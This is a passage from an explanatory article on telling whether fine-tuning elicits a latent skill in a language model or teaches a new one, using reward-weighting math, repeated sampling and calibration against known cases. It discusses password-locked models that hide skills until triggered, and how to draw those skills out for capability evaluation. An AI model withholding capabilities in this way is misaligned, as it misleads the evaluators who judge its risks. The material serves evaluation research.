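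Their formal argument concerns reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. If p₀(y) is the original probability of answer y, R(y) its reward and β the strength of the penalty (here unrelated to the exponent of a power law), the best distribution is

q(y) ∝ p₀(y) × e^(R(y)/β)

Training of this kind multiplies existing probabilities, so it can't produce an answer that had a probability of zero, but it can cause very large gains. Suppose the model answers correctly 1% of the time, and correct answers earn a reward that is higher by 7 × β. Training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e⁷, or about 1,100, so the model now answers correctly 92% of the time. The test score has risen by 91 points, although the model could produce all of these answers before. Li and Liu therefore argue that a gain, however large, isn't enough to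 show that training created a capability.

They distinguish four situations. The model may already produce the behaviour regularly. It may produce it only rarely, so that it appears after many attempts. The behaviour may depend on a series of unlikely intermediate steps, which ordinary sampling hardly ever completes and which may require search or tools. Or the model may be unable to produce it without new information. Imitating demonstrations can elicit an existing behaviour or create a new one, depending on where the demonstrations come from. Solutions from a stronger model, for instance, may contain behaviours that the trained model would never have produced.

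This suggests giving the original model many attempts at each problem before any fine-tuning. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 300. If the original model sometimes solves the problems, a steady data-scaling curve on them is probably a sign of growing reliability. The answers must be hard to guess, because on a question with four options, random guessing succeeds at least once in 16 attempts 99% of the time.

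Li and Liu argue, without experiments, that accessible support has no single correct estimate, because what counts as accessible depends on the budget for sampling, search and training. Many attempts without the password might never reveal a password-locked skill that one demonstration unlocks, so an evaluator who wants to call that skill accessible has to include a little training in the budget. But then any new rule that a model can learn from one demonstration also counts as accessible, and the claim that a skill learned from few examples was latent becomes true by definition. This may be acceptable for assessing risk, where the effort an outsider would need to elicit the skill matters more than its origin, but not for finding out what pretraining taught the model.

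### Calibration with known cases

Evaluators can avoid much of this dispute by comparing the unknown skill with skills whose status they know. The procedure treats curve reading like a medical test, which doctors first try on people known to be healthy or ill:

1. Choose several skills that the model is known to have and several that it is known to lack. Match them to the unknown task in answer length, format, score before training and difficulty.
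2. Measure all the curves with the same training sizes, recipe, number of runs and scoring.
3. Calculate one summary for each curve, chosen in advance, such as the number of examples needed for half of the total gain.
4. Compare the unknown skill's value with both groups.

Suppose it takes 2 to 40 examples to reach half of the gain on skills the model was known to have before fine-tuning, and 150 to 2,000 on skills it was known to lack. If the unknown skill took 10 examples, that would suggest fine-tuning elicited the skill rather than taught it, while 80 would leave the question open. Without the comparison, the evaluator would have no reason to call 80 examples few or many.

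Password-locked models are built with hidden skills, so we know the skills are present. The same is true of the models in *The Elicitation Game*. Hofstätter and colleagues found that fine-tuning worked best at bringing out those skills, though putting worked examples in the prompt and supplying the start of the answer also had some success. Those two methods leave the weights unchanged, so they can confirm that a model already has a skill, but a failure to bring it out is only weak evidence that the skill is missing.

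Skills that a model lacks are harder to find, because developers rarely know everything in its pretraining data. Candidates include the grammar of an invented language, events from after the data ends, and material that developers withheld from training. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* withheld country capitals, for example. Even an invented grammar may resemble real ones that the model knows. Randomly shuffled answers give a useful baseline, since any apparent gain on them must come from noise or format.

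The prerequisite experiment of Donoway and colleagues is a closer match. An evaluator can take a model that lacks a skill, teach the skill to one copy in a different form, and then fine-tune both copies on the same examples. The copies differ only in prior knowledge, and the task, answer format and test are the same for both curves. This works best with small models and harmless skills, because the evaluator has to be sure what the untaught copy lacks.

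Calibrating on skills known to be present or absent before fine-tuning lets us estimate the probability that an unknown skill was present. Suppose 8 of 10 skills known to be present and 2 of 10 known to be absent have an early plateau. An early plateau for the unknown skill then multiplies the odds that it was present by 0.8/0.2, or 4. That would raise a prior probability of 50% to 80%, or one of 20% to 50%. But with only ten skills in each group, the 95% interval for the factor runs from about 1.1 to 14, so the plateau could be anything from almost no evidence to quite strong evidence.

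The number of known cases therefore limits the conclusion as much as the number of runs per curve does. Twenty known skills at 24 runs each take 480 runs, more than most evaluations could do for a single question. A developer could reuse those runs across many evaluations of the same model with the same recipe. The known cases also have to resemble the unknown one. A calibration set made up entirely of skills locked by fine-tuning, which are easy to unlock, could lead evaluators to classify some latent skills as taught.
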